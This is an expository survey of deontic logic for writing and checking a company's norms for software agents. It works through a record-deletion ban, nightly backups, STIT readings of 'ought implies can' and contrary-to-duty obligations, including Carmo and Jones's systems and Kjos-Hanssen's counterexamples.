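The last two steps have the same form as the argument about parents. But someone issued "honour your father or your mother", whereas O(d∨e) is only a weakened form of Od, and Od conflicts with the norm we are combining O(d∨e) with.

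Van der Torre and Tan therefore control the order of the steps. Obligations that are jointly possible can be combined in the first phase, and monotonicity can be applied only in the second, when obligations can no longer be combined. The norms about parents still yield "honour your father", because that derivation combines first and weakens afterwards. The derivation of Oe fails because it weakens first. The method needs a separate operator for each phase, which Strasser and colleagues describe as intuitively strange.

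Another way out is to keep aggregation and drop monotonicity. The logic E with axiom C doesn't explode, but from Od and O(d→a) it yields only O(d∧a), not Oa. Adding axiom K restores the inference to Oa, but O⊤ must then be false to prevent the explosion. Since (φ∧ψ)→φ is a logical truth, O⊤ would make it obligatory, and K would then give O(φ∧ψ)→Oφ, which brings back monotonicity and the explosion with it. Goble concludes that a logic of this kind should rule out obligatory tautologies. This is a reason to accept the weaker violability principle that doesn't depend on what obligations mean. Even then, a milder explosion remains. Since d is equivalent to ¬d→(d∧e), K turns Od and O¬d into O(d∧e), a duty to delete the records and email them to a stranger.

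Jackson has also challenged aggregation where no norms conflict. Attila and Genghis are driving their chariots at each other, and neither will swerve. It would be better if either swerved, but if both did, the collision would be worse. Jackson says that each ought to swerve and that it ought not to be the case that both do. Cariani doubts this description, and adds that theories built to fit it tend to invalidate a more plausible inference, from Oφ and Oψ to O(φ∨ψ). A company with two agents in this position can avoid the problem by requiring that exactly one of them give way.

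For a written code, the two-phase order seems best. The two operators look less strange if the first covers the norms the company issued and their combinations, and the second covers what follows from them. A proposition is then obligatory in the second sense exactly when it follows from some set of issued norms that can all be fulfilled together. The checker can remove inevitable conclusions at the end. If the code has no conflicts, ordinary aggregation gives the same results more simply.

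### Replacement of equivalents

Replacement is the rule RE of the logic E. It follows from full monotonicity, because equivalent formulas imply each other, so a logic without replacement must also restrict monotonicity.

Without replacement of logical equivalents, the company could have the norm d→a but not the equivalent ¬a→¬d. The same logged behavior would then breach a norm under one wording but not under the other. Rewording the code, even equivalently, could change what the agent has to do, and a search for conflicts would miss norms that clash only after rewording.

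The argument against replacement is that it makes restrictions on other rules easy to evade. Given Od and O¬d, monotonicity yields O(d∨e) and O(¬d∨e). These two are compatible, so restricted aggregation combines them into O((d∨e)∧(¬d∨e)). The formula inside is equivalent to e, so replacement yields Oe. Goble's chapter also covers logics that tolerate conflicts by limiting replacement. But the two-phase order already blocks this derivation, and it has smaller drawbacks than limiting replacement, which makes a norm's force depend on its wording.

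A checker can also merge norms that aren't equivalent. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) translates norms into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which each solution is a possible set of facts. The translation turns O(d→a) and d→Oa into the same constraint, although they aren't equivalent in SDL. In the four-world model of the deletion norm, O(d→a) is true everywhere and Oa nowhere, so d→Oa is false at any world where the agent deletes. Gupta and colleagues note that the condition is evaluated at different worlds in the two formulas, but the shared constraint doesn't record this. A checker should treat two norms as the same only if it can prove them equivalent. For norms without nested operators, this takes a truth table with eight rows for the letters d, a and s.

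### Permission

If we define Pφ as ¬O¬φ, denying O⊤ makes contradictions such as d∧¬d permitted, because their negations aren't obligatory. With full monotonicity, nothing is obligatory, so everything is permitted. With restricted monotonicity, there are three possible responses.

We could accept the permission to delete and not delete the same records as harmless, since no one can do both and no log will contain an act it excuses. That answer works for the weaker violability principle, which concerns only logical truths. But the axiom Oφ→◊¬φ also permits an unapproved deletion while a working signature check makes one impossible, and an agent that relies on that permission can act on it once the check fails. Hodge finds a similar problem in Kant's ethics. Kant holds that a world in which everyone always lies is contradictory, so the logic would permit lying precisely when it is universal.

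The second response defines permission as ¬O\*¬φ ∧ ◊φ, so that only what is possible can be permitted. Expanding O\* shows that this is equivalent to ¬O¬φ ∧ ◊φ, the ordinary permission of SDL with possibility added. An unapproved deletion is then never permitted, because it is impossible while the check works and forbidden when the check fails. Anderson's restriction to contingent propositions also requires ◊¬φ. An agent on a read-only database would then have no permission to leave the records alone, because no one can delete them. Software that flags whatever isn't permitted would flag the agent for doing nothing, so it is better to leave out this extra condition.

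Finally, permission could be an operator of its own, true only of what someone has explicitly permitted. If the company has no rule about exporting records, the first two definitions permit the agent to export them, while under an independent operator the export is neither permitted nor forbidden. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) treat permissive norms separately and require them to be coherent with the norms that impose duties. Explicit permissions can also serve as exceptions, as when a company bans all deletion but permits deletion with approval. In SDL these rules, O¬d and P(d∧a), contradict each other. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, distinguish norms from the obligations and permissions that result from them. Only the norms may conflict, so the exception can defeat the ban before anyone draws conclusions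 about what the agent may do.

An agent with broad access should have explicit permissions, since its designers can't foresee everything they would want to forbid. A checker still needs the second definition to determine whether a possible act is forbidden.

### The logics compared

All the logics in the table keep replacement of equivalents. DPM.1 and DPM.2 are Goble's logics with monotonicity restricted by permission.

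| Logic | Monotonicity | Aggregation | O⊤ | Conflict between Oφ and O¬φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDL | yes | yes | always true | impossible |
| O\* (SDL with ◊¬φ added) | if the conclusion can be false | yes | always false | impossible |
| E with M, ¬O⊥ and O⊤ | yes | no | always true | allowed |
| E with C | no | yes | left open | allowed |
| E with C, K and ¬O⊤ | no | yes | always false | allowed, but φ∧ψ becomes obligatory for every ψ |
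| DPM.1 | if the premise is permitted | yes | always true | allowed |
| DPM.2 | if the premise is permitted | if the conjunction is permitted | always true | allowed |
| Two-phase logic | second phase only | first phase only, if jointly possible | follows from any obligation | allowed |

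## When is it the agent that can violate the norm?

The formulas so far do not show whose obligation they describe. Suppose a company requires a backup of its customer records every night, and one morning the backup is missing. A checker can report a violation, but not whether the disk failed, another program erased the copy, or the agent never made one. To tell these cases apart, a logic has to represent what each agent could do.

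### Choices

The best-known logic of this kind is STIT, short for "seeing to it that". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in 1988, and John Horty developed a version with obligations in 2001. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, use a simple form that covers one moment at a time. A moment is a set of open worlds, so □φ means that φ holds throughout the moment and no agent can change it. Each agent's options divide the moment into groups of worlds, called choices. An agent acts by picking one of its groups, but other agents help to determine which world in that group becomes actual. For an agent i,

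[i]φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in the choice that agent i makes at w.

The formula [i]φ means "agent i sees to it that φ". It is a strong claim, because φ must hold whatever everyone else does.

The four-world model of the deletion norm already has this form. The agent deletes in worlds 1 and 2, so its choices are {1,2} and {3,4}. If the manager decides at the same time, the manager's choices are {1,3}, to approve, and {2,4}, to refuse. The agent can see to it that d→a by leaving the records alone, and the manager can do so by approving. If the agent deletes, it guarantees neither d→a nor its negation, because the manager may approve or refuse.

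STIT assumes that agents are independent, meaning that every combination of their choices is possible. A working signature check conflicts with this assumption if the agent's options are "delete" and "don't delete", because the agent cannot delete when the manager refuses to sign. The options should instead be to send a delete command or not, since the agent can do either whatever the manager decides.

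Automated reasoning is harder with several agents. Lyon and van Berkel report that basic STIT is NP-complete for a single agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several, which makes the multi-agent case at least as hard as problems known to need exponential time.

### Ten meanings of "can"

Let Oᵢφ mean "it ought to be the case for agent i that φ". Van Berkel and Lyon collected ten readings of "ought implies can", which differ in what Oᵢφ has to imply.

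| Reading | Oᵢφ implies | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬Oᵢ¬φ | the agent has no contrary duty |
| Actual possibility | ◊φ | φ can still come true |
| Ability | ◊[i]φ | the agent has a choice that guarantees φ |
| Violability | ◊¬φ | φ can fail |
| Refrainability | ◊[i]¬[i]φ | the agent can see to it that it does not guarantee φ |
| Opportunity | ◊φ ∧ ◊¬φ | φ can still go either way |
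| Ability and opportunity | ◊[i]φ ∧ ◊φ ∧ ◊¬φ | the agent can guarantee φ, and φ can fail |
| Control | ◊[i]φ ∧ ◊[i]¬φ | the agent can guarantee φ and can guarantee its opposite |
| Normatively can | Oᵢ◊φ | φ ought to be possible |
| Normatively able | Oᵢ◊[i]φ | the agent ought to be able to guarantee φ |

For the deletion norm, world 2 is enough to satisfy violability, and it doesn't matter whether the agent or the manager made the difference.

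Refrainability is meant to make the violation depend on the agent. STIT treats refraining as something an agent does, so refrainability requires the agent to have a choice that ensures it doesn't guarantee φ. For example, an agent that deletes while the manager is still deciding doesn't guarantee d→a, although d→a may still turn out true.

Opportunity requires φ to still be unsettled. The morning after a missed backup, the duty to have made one the night before fails this test because nobody can change what happened.

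Control requires that the agent can settle the matter either way without anyone's help. Van Berkel and Lyon tentatively attribute this reading to the philosopher Michael Stocker, who discussed the view that people act freely only if they are able to do a thing and also able not to do it.

Refrainability looks stronger than violability, but in basic STIT it follows from it:

1. Suppose ◊¬φ. Then φ is false at some open world v.
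2. Every world in agent i's choice at v makes [i]φ false, because that choice contains v.
3. So [i]¬[i]φ is true at v, and therefore ◊[i]¬[i]φ.

The converse also holds. If an agent's choice doesn't guarantee φ, then φ is false somewhere in that choice, so ◊¬φ. The two readings are therefore equivalent, and refrainability requires less of an agent than the word implies. For example, an agent with read-only access, whose only option is to do nothing about backups, can "refrain" from seeing to it that there is a backup if one may fail to appear.

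### Two defined operators

Van Berkel and Lyon use a normal modal operator for obligation, so Oᵢ⊤ is a theorem and violability cannot hold for Oᵢ itself. They therefore define two further operators:

- weak deliberative obligation, Oᵢφ ∧ ◊¬φ
- strong deliberative obligation, Oᵢφ ∧ ◊[i]¬φ

The weak one is O\* with an agent attached. The strong one requires that the agent have a choice that guarantees the violation.

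They then order the logics by strength. The weakest assumes little about which worlds are ideal for an agent, and there are four conditions that one can add to it in any combination:

- The agent has at least one ideal world.
- All its ideal worlds are open.
- If a world is ideal, so is every other world in the same choice of the agent.
- At least one choice contains only ideal worlds.

The sixteen combinations, some of them equivalent, form a partial order. For each reading, van Berkel and Lyon identify the weakest logic in which it is a theorem. Logical possibility requires an ideal world, actual possibility requires an open ideal world, and ability requires a choice whose worlds are all open and ideal. Anyone who accepts the ability reading must therefore accept the other two.

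The ordering is less informative about the violable readings, because these hold only for the defined operators. With the weak operator, as with O\*, the violability principle is true by definition, so even the weakest system has it as a theorem. Control appears at the same point in the order as plain ability because the strong operator already includes ◊[i]¬φ, and the logic has to supply only ◊[i]φ. Van Berkel and Lyon admit that their solution may look ad hoc, and suggest making the deliberative operators primitive or using sanction constants such as Anderson's.

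*A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (Van Berkel, 2023) solves the problem by giving each agent its own list of obligatory propositions (sets of worlds), as in a neighbourhood model. Oᵢ is then non-normal, and each of the ten readings can be an axiom about Oᵢ itself. Control, for instance, requires every set on the agent's list to contain all the worlds in one of the agent's choices and none of the worlds in another.

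In the resulting order, control implies "ability and opportunity", which implies all the other readings except the two normative ones. Those two are independent of the rest and of each other. In the earlier order, "normatively able" implied "normatively can" only because the normal operator allowed the step from Oᵢ◊[i]φ to Oᵢ◊φ. Van Berkel also replaces the formula for logical possibility with Oᵢφ → ¬Oᵢ⊥, to rule out impossible duties without ruling out conflicts between duties.

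### Two agents and one backup

Control is stronger than violability even in basic STIT. Let b stand for "there is a backup of the records", and suppose two agents can each make one. The rows are agent 1's choices and the columns are agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 makes a backup | Agent 2 makes no backup |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 makes a backup** | b is true | b is true |
| **Agent 1 makes no backup** | b is true | **b is false** |

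A backup is missing in one of the four worlds, so ◊¬b is true. Each agent can guarantee a backup by making one, so ◊[1]b and ◊[2]b are also true. But neither agent has control, because neither can guarantee that there is no backup. Agent 1 would need a row in which b is false throughout, but both rows contain a world where b is true, so ◊[1]¬b is false. ◊[2]¬b is false by the same argument about the columns.

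The deletion norm has the same structure while the manager is deciding, since d→a is false in only one of the four worlds. An agent that deletes then cannot guarantee a violation, because the manager may approve. If obligations required control, the agent would have no duty to obtain approval until the manager had refused, so it could escape the norm by deleting before the manager answers.

### Whose violation is a missing backup?

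A missing backup is a particular agent's violation only if that agent could have guaranteed a backup. Violability and refrainability aren't enough, since the read-only agent satisfies both. "Ability and opportunity" is therefore the reading to require. It rules out an obligation for the read-only agent but allows both O₁b and O₂b. If both hold and there is no backup, each agent has violated its obligation.

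One agent brings about the violation by itself only if a stronger condition holds. Lyon and van Berkel describe a cyclist, Jade, who ought to ride on the left and can do so, but sees to it that she doesn't. The corresponding formula for agent 1 is O₁b ∧ [1]¬b. This formula can be true only if agent 1 has a choice that guarantees ¬b, so this kind of violation requires control.

If a designer allows only obligations over which the agent has control, neither O₁b nor O₂b can hold, so a missing backup violates nobody's obligation. The company would have been better off with one agent, because an agent working alone controls whether there is a backup, and O₁b can then hold. Once the company adds a second agent as a precaution, neither agent is obliged to ensure there is a backup.

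Van Berkel's own doubt about control is that it excludes cases where agents have to coordinate and each contributes only partly to a good outcome. For example, two agents might each have to make half of a backup. Either agent could ensure that the backup is incomplete, but neither could ensure that it is complete. "Ability and opportunity" also excludes this shared duty.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) distinguishes two forms of responsibility that roughly match these two standards. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented it. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last alternative.

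Shi's example is a prisoner in Montana who could receive clemency only if a board recommended it and the governor then granted it. If the prisoner goes free, the board and the governor are both counterfactually responsible, since either could have prevented the release. Neither is responsible for seeing to it, because neither could guarantee the release from the start. A missing backup is similar, because it takes two agents to bring it about and either could have prevented it.

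In Shi's models the agents take turns. If agent 1 goes first and makes no backup, agent 2 controls whether there is one. Requiring control at each moment would put the whole duty on whichever agent acts last, and the other could avoid it by acting early. On Shi's definition, agent 2 would still not be responsible for seeing to it that the backup is missing, because it could not guarantee that outcome at the start.

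Counterfactual responsibility can include too many agents. When an agent deletes records without approval, the manager could have prevented the violation by approving the deletion, but nobody would conclude that the manager broke the norm. The company has to specify which agent each norm is for. The readings of "can" then help determine whether that agent could have such an obligation.

### Norms about an agent's own choices

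A designer can make it clearer who broke a norm by writing the norm about the agent's choice instead of the outcome. Agent 1's norm becomes O₁[1]b, which means it ought to be the case that agent 1 sees to it that there is a backup. In the table, [1]b is true exactly in the row where agent 1 makes a backup. Agent 1 controls whether [1]b is true, but not whether b is true.

The same move works whenever an agent has ability and opportunity for φ. Control over [i]φ requires ◊[i][i]φ and ◊[i]¬[i]φ, which in basic STIT are equivalent to ◊[i]φ and ◊¬φ, together the conditions for ability and opportunity. Horty's logic makes Oᵢφ and Oᵢ[i]φ equivalent, so every obligation in it concerns the agent's own choice. Van Berkel conjectures that adding the step from Oᵢφ to Oᵢ[i]φ leaves at most six of the ten readings distinct. For example, actual possibility then implies ability, because Oᵢ[i]φ requires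 [i]φ to be possible.

Traffic law also works this way. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, Jade and another cyclist, Kai, are riding towards each other, and they collide if one keeps to the left and the other to the right. Neither can guarantee or rule out a collision. But each chooses which side to ride on, and the law requires both to keep left. If only Kai rides on the right, they collide and Kai alone has broken the law.

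In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) writes every obligation as a requirement to take a particular action, chosen because its expected outcome is best. Each decision point offers at least two actions, so an agent can always violate such an obligation by doing something else. The logic leaves out simultaneous actions, so it doesn't cover two agents deciding at once whether to make a backup.

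In the backup example, writing norms about choices has drawbacks. Under O₁[1]b, agent 1 commits a violation whenever it makes no backup, even if agent 2 has made one. If both agents have such a norm and comply, they make two copies every night. If only agent 1 has one, agent 2 commits no violation by standing by when agent 1 fails.

Even a norm about the agent's own choice can require too much, because "seeing to it" means guaranteeing the result. If the disk can fail after the agent has done everything right, ◊[1]b is false, so on the ability reading the agent has no obligation to see to it that there is a backup. A safer norm requires a step that the agent can guarantee, such as starting the backup job.

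An agent might also give up an ability on purpose, such as its write access to the backup server. If obligation requires ability, its duty to make backups would then lapse. Van Berkel raises this problem with the philosopher Peter Vranas's example of someone who puts off an essay until it is too late to finish. He leaves the formal treatment of the problem to future work. Until there is a solution, a company can add a separate norm against giving up access that the agent's duties require.

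For the nightly backup, the company can have the agents act in turn. Agent 1 must make a backup by midnight, and agent 2 must make one after midnight if there is none. Disk failures aside, each agent then controls whether it complies. One copy is enough on a normal night. If agent 1 fails and agent 2 makes the backup, only agent 1 has broken a norm, but if there is still no backup in the morning, both agents have.

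## What does an agent owe after a violation?

Agent 2 must make the backup only if agent 1 has failed to make it. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that takes effect when an agent violates another obligation. In the deletion example, the duty to send a report after deleting records without approval is also a contrary-to-duty obligation. That rule has appeared only in English so far because SDL has no good way to express it.

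### Chisholm's puzzle

Let u stand for d∧¬a, an unapproved deletion. Suppose the company has three rules, and the agent has already broken one of them:

- **The ban:** there must be no unapproved deletion.
- **The no-report rule:** if there is no unapproved deletion, the agent must not send a report, because false alarms waste the security team's time.
- **The report rule:** if there is an unapproved deletion, the agent must send a report.
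- **The fact:** there is an unapproved deletion.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963. In the version that Gupta and colleagues retell, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others, so a good translation into logic should preserve both features.

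SDL offers two ways to write a conditional duty. The O can cover the whole conditional, as in O(φ→ψ), or only its second half, as in φ→Oψ. Chisholm's wording suggests the first form for the no-report rule and the second for the report rule:

O¬u, O(¬u→¬s), u→Os, u.

The ban and the no-report rule give O¬s by axiom K. The report rule and the fact that the agent violated the ban give Os. Axiom D rules out having both, so the translation is inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction in an example about apologising, and concludes that something must be wrong with the formalisation, SDL or our intuitions.

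Writing the report rule as O(u→s) removes the contradiction but makes the rule redundant. Since ¬u implies u→s, the ban O¬u already implies O(u→s) by monotonicity. Os no longer follows, but O¬s still follows from the other two rules, so an agent that has deleted the records would have a duty not to report the deletion.

The remaining option is to keep u→Os and write the no-report rule as ¬u→O¬s. The no-report rule is then redundant, because it follows from the truth of u. This version yields Os, but with the ban it also yields O(¬u∧s), which says that the agent ought not to delete without approval and ought to send a report. This is the "pragmatic oddity" that Prakken and Sergot found in Jones and Pörn's earlier system. The two duties even contradict each other if a report must by definition describe a real breach, because no world can contain such a report without an unapproved deletion.

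Requiring obligations to be violable doesn't solve the puzzle. O\* keeps axiom K and the consistency principle, so the first translation is still contradictory. Its restricted form of monotonicity still lets us derive O\*(u→s) from O\*¬u, as long as the agent could delete without approval and send no report.

### Ranking the worlds

SDL divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, and an agent that has broken the ban is in a non-ideal world whether or not it reports the violation. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) argues that a logic with only these two grades can't express repair duties. Fulfilling a repair duty leads to a world that is better than it would have been otherwise but still not ideal. Contracts contain many such duties, such as informing the other party of a delay, replacing defective goods or paying a penalty.

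Calegari and colleagues read a norm as a preference between situations that are alike in everything else. This is enough to rank the four combinations of u and s. The ban puts each world without an unapproved deletion above the world with one that has the same value for s. The no-report rule prefers silence if there has been no such deletion, and the report rule prefers a report if there has. Together they give a complete order:

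| Rank | World | Unapproved deletion | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | w₁ | no | no |
| 2 | w₂ | no | yes |
| 3 | w₃ | yes | yes |
| 4 (worst) | w₄ | yes | no |

The Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson (not the critic of Jones and Pörn) used rankings of this kind in 1969 to interpret conditional obligation, and Lennart Åqvist later developed axiom systems for it. Let O(ψ/φ) mean "given φ, ψ is obligatory". Then

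O(ψ/φ) is true if and only if ψ is true in all the best worlds where φ is true.

An unconditional obligation Oψ is short for O(ψ/⊤), so it concerns the best worlds overall.

All three of the company's rules are true in this ranking. The best world, w₁, contains no unapproved deletion, so O¬u is true. w₁ is also the better of the two worlds without an unapproved deletion, so O(¬s/¬u) is true. w₃ is the better of the two worlds with an unapproved deletion, so O(s/u) is true. The rules remain true if the actual world is w₃ or w₄, so they are consistent with the breach. The report rule is also no longer redundant, because swapping w₃ and w₄ in the ranking would make it false and leave the other two true.

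This approach is weak on what the agent ought to do now. Åqvist's systems don't allow factual detachment, the expected inference of Os from O(s/u) and u, because Os concerns the best worlds overall, and in w₁ there is no report. They do allow deontic detachment, the inference of Oψ from O(ψ/φ) and Oφ. Applied to the ban and the no-report rule, it gives O¬s. The only unconditional conclusion about reports is therefore that the agent should not send one, even after it has deleted the records.

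Factual detachment, which infers O(q) from O(q/p) and p, can't simply be added. O(u/u) is a theorem, because u is true in every world where u is true. If u means that an agent deleted without approval, and the agent did so, factual detachment would imply that it had a duty to. The same reasoning would make everything true obligatory, as in Mally's system.

### From a conditional duty to a present one

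Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, study a real case with the structure of Chisholm's puzzle. Under the European Union's data protection law, a company must process personal data lawfully, and must erase data that it has processed unlawfully. Suppose the company has also agreed with a customer to keep the data if the processing is lawful. If it has processed some data unlawfully, it should now erase that data.

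Åqvist's systems do allow detachment from a condition that is settled, that is, true in every world of the model. Using this version here would require □u, meaning that every world contains an unapproved deletion. But □u contradicts the ban in Åqvist's stronger systems and makes every unconditional obligation true in the weakest. One could withdraw the ban because nobody can comply with it any longer, but this means revising the list of norms after every breach, and a checker needs the ban to recognise the breach.

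Ciabattoni and colleagues instead separate two meanings of "ψ is obligatory". It can mean that ψ is obligatory given no information about the situation, or that ψ is obligatory given what is now known. For the second meaning they define a new operator, the detached obligation. The agent has a detached obligation to make ψ true, based on φ, if these five conditions hold:

1. O(ψ/φ) is true.
2. φ is true.
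3. φ∧ψ is possible, so the agent can comply.
4. φ∧¬ψ is possible, so the agent can violate the obligation.
5. ¬φ is possible, so φ is not a trivial condition.

After an unapproved deletion, the agent has a detached obligation to report. The fourth condition is a form of the violability principle, under which an obligation must be possible to violate. It stops O(u/u), where u is deletion without approval, from producing a duty to delete without approval, because u∧¬u is impossible.

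Ciabattoni and colleagues also distinguish deciding what to do from judging what someone has done. An agent that is deciding can set aside whatever is already settled, so they define a "deliberative" obligation, which covers only matters still unknown and gives way to a more specific permission to the contrary. Once u is among the known facts, the ban and O¬s both drop out of the agent's deliberation, which leaves the duty to report. Their method also returns the norms and facts that produced the duty, so an agent could log why it sent the report.

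The checker judges whether the agent violated a norm. Ciabattoni and colleagues write a violation of a conditional norm as O(ψ/φ)∧φ∧¬ψ, where the condition φ is true and the required ψ is false. By this test, the agent in w₃ broke the ban and obeyed the report rule, and the no-report rule did not apply. But O¬s is also derivable, and the agent's report makes ¬s false, so a checker that also tested derived obligations would count the required report as a violation. The checker should therefore test only the norms the company issued.

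### Carmo and Jones: what is still available?

In a series of systems published between 1997 and 2022, Carmo and Jones tied an agent's duties to what can still happen. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, give a compact definition, which works in three steps:

1. The set av(w) contains the worlds that are still available at w.
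2. For any set of worlds X, called a context, ob(X) is the list of propositions that are obligatory in that context.
3. φ is an actual obligation at w if [φ] is in ob(av(w)) and φ is false in at least one world in av(w).

This is a neighbourhood model in which the list depends on the available worlds. The last clause is the axiom Oφ → ◊¬φ, where ◊ ranges over those worlds, so every actual obligation can be violated.

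The definition doesn't specify what goes on the lists. For the deletion example, let us put a proposition on ob(X) if it is true in the best world in X, using the ranking above. As the agent acts, worlds become unavailable and its duties change:

| Stage | Available worlds | Best of these | Actual obligations about u or s alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ | w₁ | ¬u and ¬s |
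| After an unapproved deletion | w₃, w₄ | w₃ | s |
| After the report | w₃ | w₃ | none |
| After the deadline passes without a report | w₄ | w₄ | none |

The last clause of the definition, which requires that a duty be violable, changes the result in the second row. The best available world is w₃, where u is true, so without that clause the agent would have a duty to have deleted the records without approval. The clause excludes u because u is true in both available worlds. The clause allows s because the report can still fail to happen, in w₄.

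The last row shows a gap in the company's rules. An agent that misses the deadline has no further duty, because the list contains nothing it can still affect. If the company wants a late report, it needs another norm that requires one.

The ban remains after the deletion. Carmo and Jones apply the same test to a second, wider set, pv(w), which contains the worlds that were potentially available. In w₃ and w₄, all four worlds are potentially available, so ¬u is still a potential obligation, and the agent has violated it. Since the two obligations have different operators, no rule combines them into a duty both to have refrained from deletion and to report it, so the pragmatic oddity doesn't arise.

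The milder oddity about war and old ladies occurs after the deletion, because u∧s is an actual obligation although u alone is not. Gabbay and Schlechta (2018) point to a similar result in Carmo and Jones's work, a derived obligation to kill someone and offer them a cigarette, and say that they don't quite understand it. A program that passes obligations to an agent should leave out anything already settled, so that the agent is told only to send the report.

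Gabbay and Schlechta also object to the violability clause. If you can't kill your grandmother, they ask, are you no longer obliged not to kill her? "No laws for jail inmates?" Their own version of the system drops the clause, mainly, they say, to simplify the machinery. The two sets of worlds partly answer this objection. A prisoner may have no actual obligation to refrain from a crime that is impossible in prison, but may still have a potential one, provided that pv(w) includes worlds where the prisoner is free. The same reasoning applies to the agent behind a working signature check.

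The conditional duty becomes actual only when its condition is settled, meaning that it is true and the agent can no longer change it. Suppose an agent has begun an unapproved deletion but can still cancel it. Then ¬u remains an actual obligation, and s doesn't become one until cancellation is impossible. Whether a condition is settled also depends on how the norm is worded. "The agent deleted the records" is settled once it has happened, but "the records are missing" may not be if there is a backup. A company rule that records must not be missing therefore gives the agent an actual duty to restore them, while a ban on deletion needs a separate rule to require restoration.

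### The trouble with the conditions

Carmo and Jones didn't fill their lists from a ranking. They imposed general conditions on ob, and Kjos-Hanssen has shown several times that these conditions have unacceptable results. His 1996 student paper found a conflict, and Carmo and Jones responded by weakening the condition that any two obligatory propositions have an obligatory intersection. This didn't go far enough. Kjos-Hanssen (2017), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, used only three other conditions:

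- **Inside the context:** whether a proposition is on ob(X) depends only on the worlds in X where it is true.
- **Narrowing:** what is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.
- **Widening:** if Y is a part of X and is obligatory in X, then in any wider context it is obligatory to be in Y or outside X.

Each looks reasonable. But suppose the company has issued only the ban, with no rule about emailing records to strangers (e), and that all four combinations of u and e are possible. The argument then runs as follows:

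1. The ban makes ¬u obligatory in the context of all worlds.
2. By narrowing, ¬u is obligatory in the context where ¬u∨¬e is true.
3. By widening, ¬u∨e is obligatory in the context of all worlds.
4. By narrowing again, ¬u∨e is obligatory in the context where u is true.
5. In that context, ¬u∨e is true exactly when e is, so e is obligatory.

An agent that has deleted the records without approval therefore ought to email them to a stranger. The same argument with ¬e in place of e shows that it also ought not to. Kjos-Hanssen calls the conclusion "patently absurd".

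This affects software as well as theory. Benzmüller and colleagues translated the logic into higher-order logic so that existing theorem provers could run it, and proved the translation faithful. Researchers have since used the logic to formalise part of the EU's AI Act. But the version that Benzmüller and colleagues translated includes all three conditions, so a prover that uses the translation will derive the absurd duties too.

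Carmo and Jones published a further revision, *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (April 2026), Kjos-Hanssen derived another anomaly from the 2022 revision's conditions. In his example, a student who can't get an A, the top grade, ought to get a C, even though a B is possible. He uses the first two conditions above and a union condition, which makes anything obligatory in each of two contexts obligatory in the context that combines them.

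The same reasoning applies to an agent with four possible outcomes, from best to worst: no unapproved deletion, a deletion with an immediate report, one with a late report, and one with no report. The agent ought not to delete if only the first two are available, and it ought to report late if only the last two are. "No deletion or a late report" is therefore obligatory in both contexts, so by the union condition it is also obligatory when all four outcomes are available. After the agent deletes the records, "no deletion or a late report" is still possible, so by narrowing it is still obligatory. Only a late report can now satisfy it, so the agent ought to report late even though it could report immediately.

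The 2026 paper also classifies every finite model of the strongest 1997 system, in which obligatory propositions always have an obligatory intersection. There are only three types. In the first, nothing is obligatory. In the second, a proposition is obligatory in a context only if it is true throughout that context, so no obligation can be violated. In the third, one world is forbidden, and the only violable obligation is to avoid it. The result doesn't cover the 2022 revision, but it shows how little the original could express. The ban on unapproved deletion excludes two worlds, w₃ and w₄, so no model of this system can contain it.

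Kjos-Hanssen checked all these results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusions has to give up one of the conditions. Narrowing is the best candidate, because it preserves an obligation as long as some way of fulfilling it remains, even a bad one that was never among the reasons for the obligation. In a 2017 paper, Kjos-Hanssen proposes starting from the ideal worlds in each context and making everything true in all of them obligatory. An obligation then has to survive narrowing only if at least one of the ideal worlds is still available. The lists for the deletion example work this way. Once the agent has deleted the records, w₁ is no longer available, and the lists start again from w₃. In the example with four outcomes, they start from the immediate report.

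A designer can therefore keep Carmo and Jones's definition of actual obligation and replace their conditions on the lists. The result is closer to Hansson and Åqvist than it first appears. Carmo and Jones had concluded that what is settled is the key to contrary-to-duty puzzles, whereas Prakken and Sergot thought a preference ordering was essential. Kjos-Hanssen finds some truth in both views. The deletion example requires both a ranking and the settled facts, which determine where in the ranking the agent now stands.

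### Chains of reparation

A company may find it easier to write the order of its duties directly into the rules. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced a connective for this in *Logic of Violations* (2006), usually written ⊗. The chain

¬u ⊗ s ⊗ h

means that the agent must not delete without approval; if it does, it must send a report; and if it doesn't send one, it must halt its work (h). Each later duty applies only after a violation of the one before it and counts as reparation for that violation. Their logic can also build chains from separate clauses, so a contract that states the ban on one page and the duty to report on another yields the first two links.

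A checker can read a chain from left to right. If the agent never deleted without approval, it complied. If it deleted without approval and then reported it, it committed a violation and repaired it. If it neither reported nor halted after such a deletion, the violation remains unrepaired. These three results are more informative than "yes" or "no", and they don't require ranking every possible world. The no-report rule stays outside the chain as an ordinary conditional norm because it isn't a reparation.

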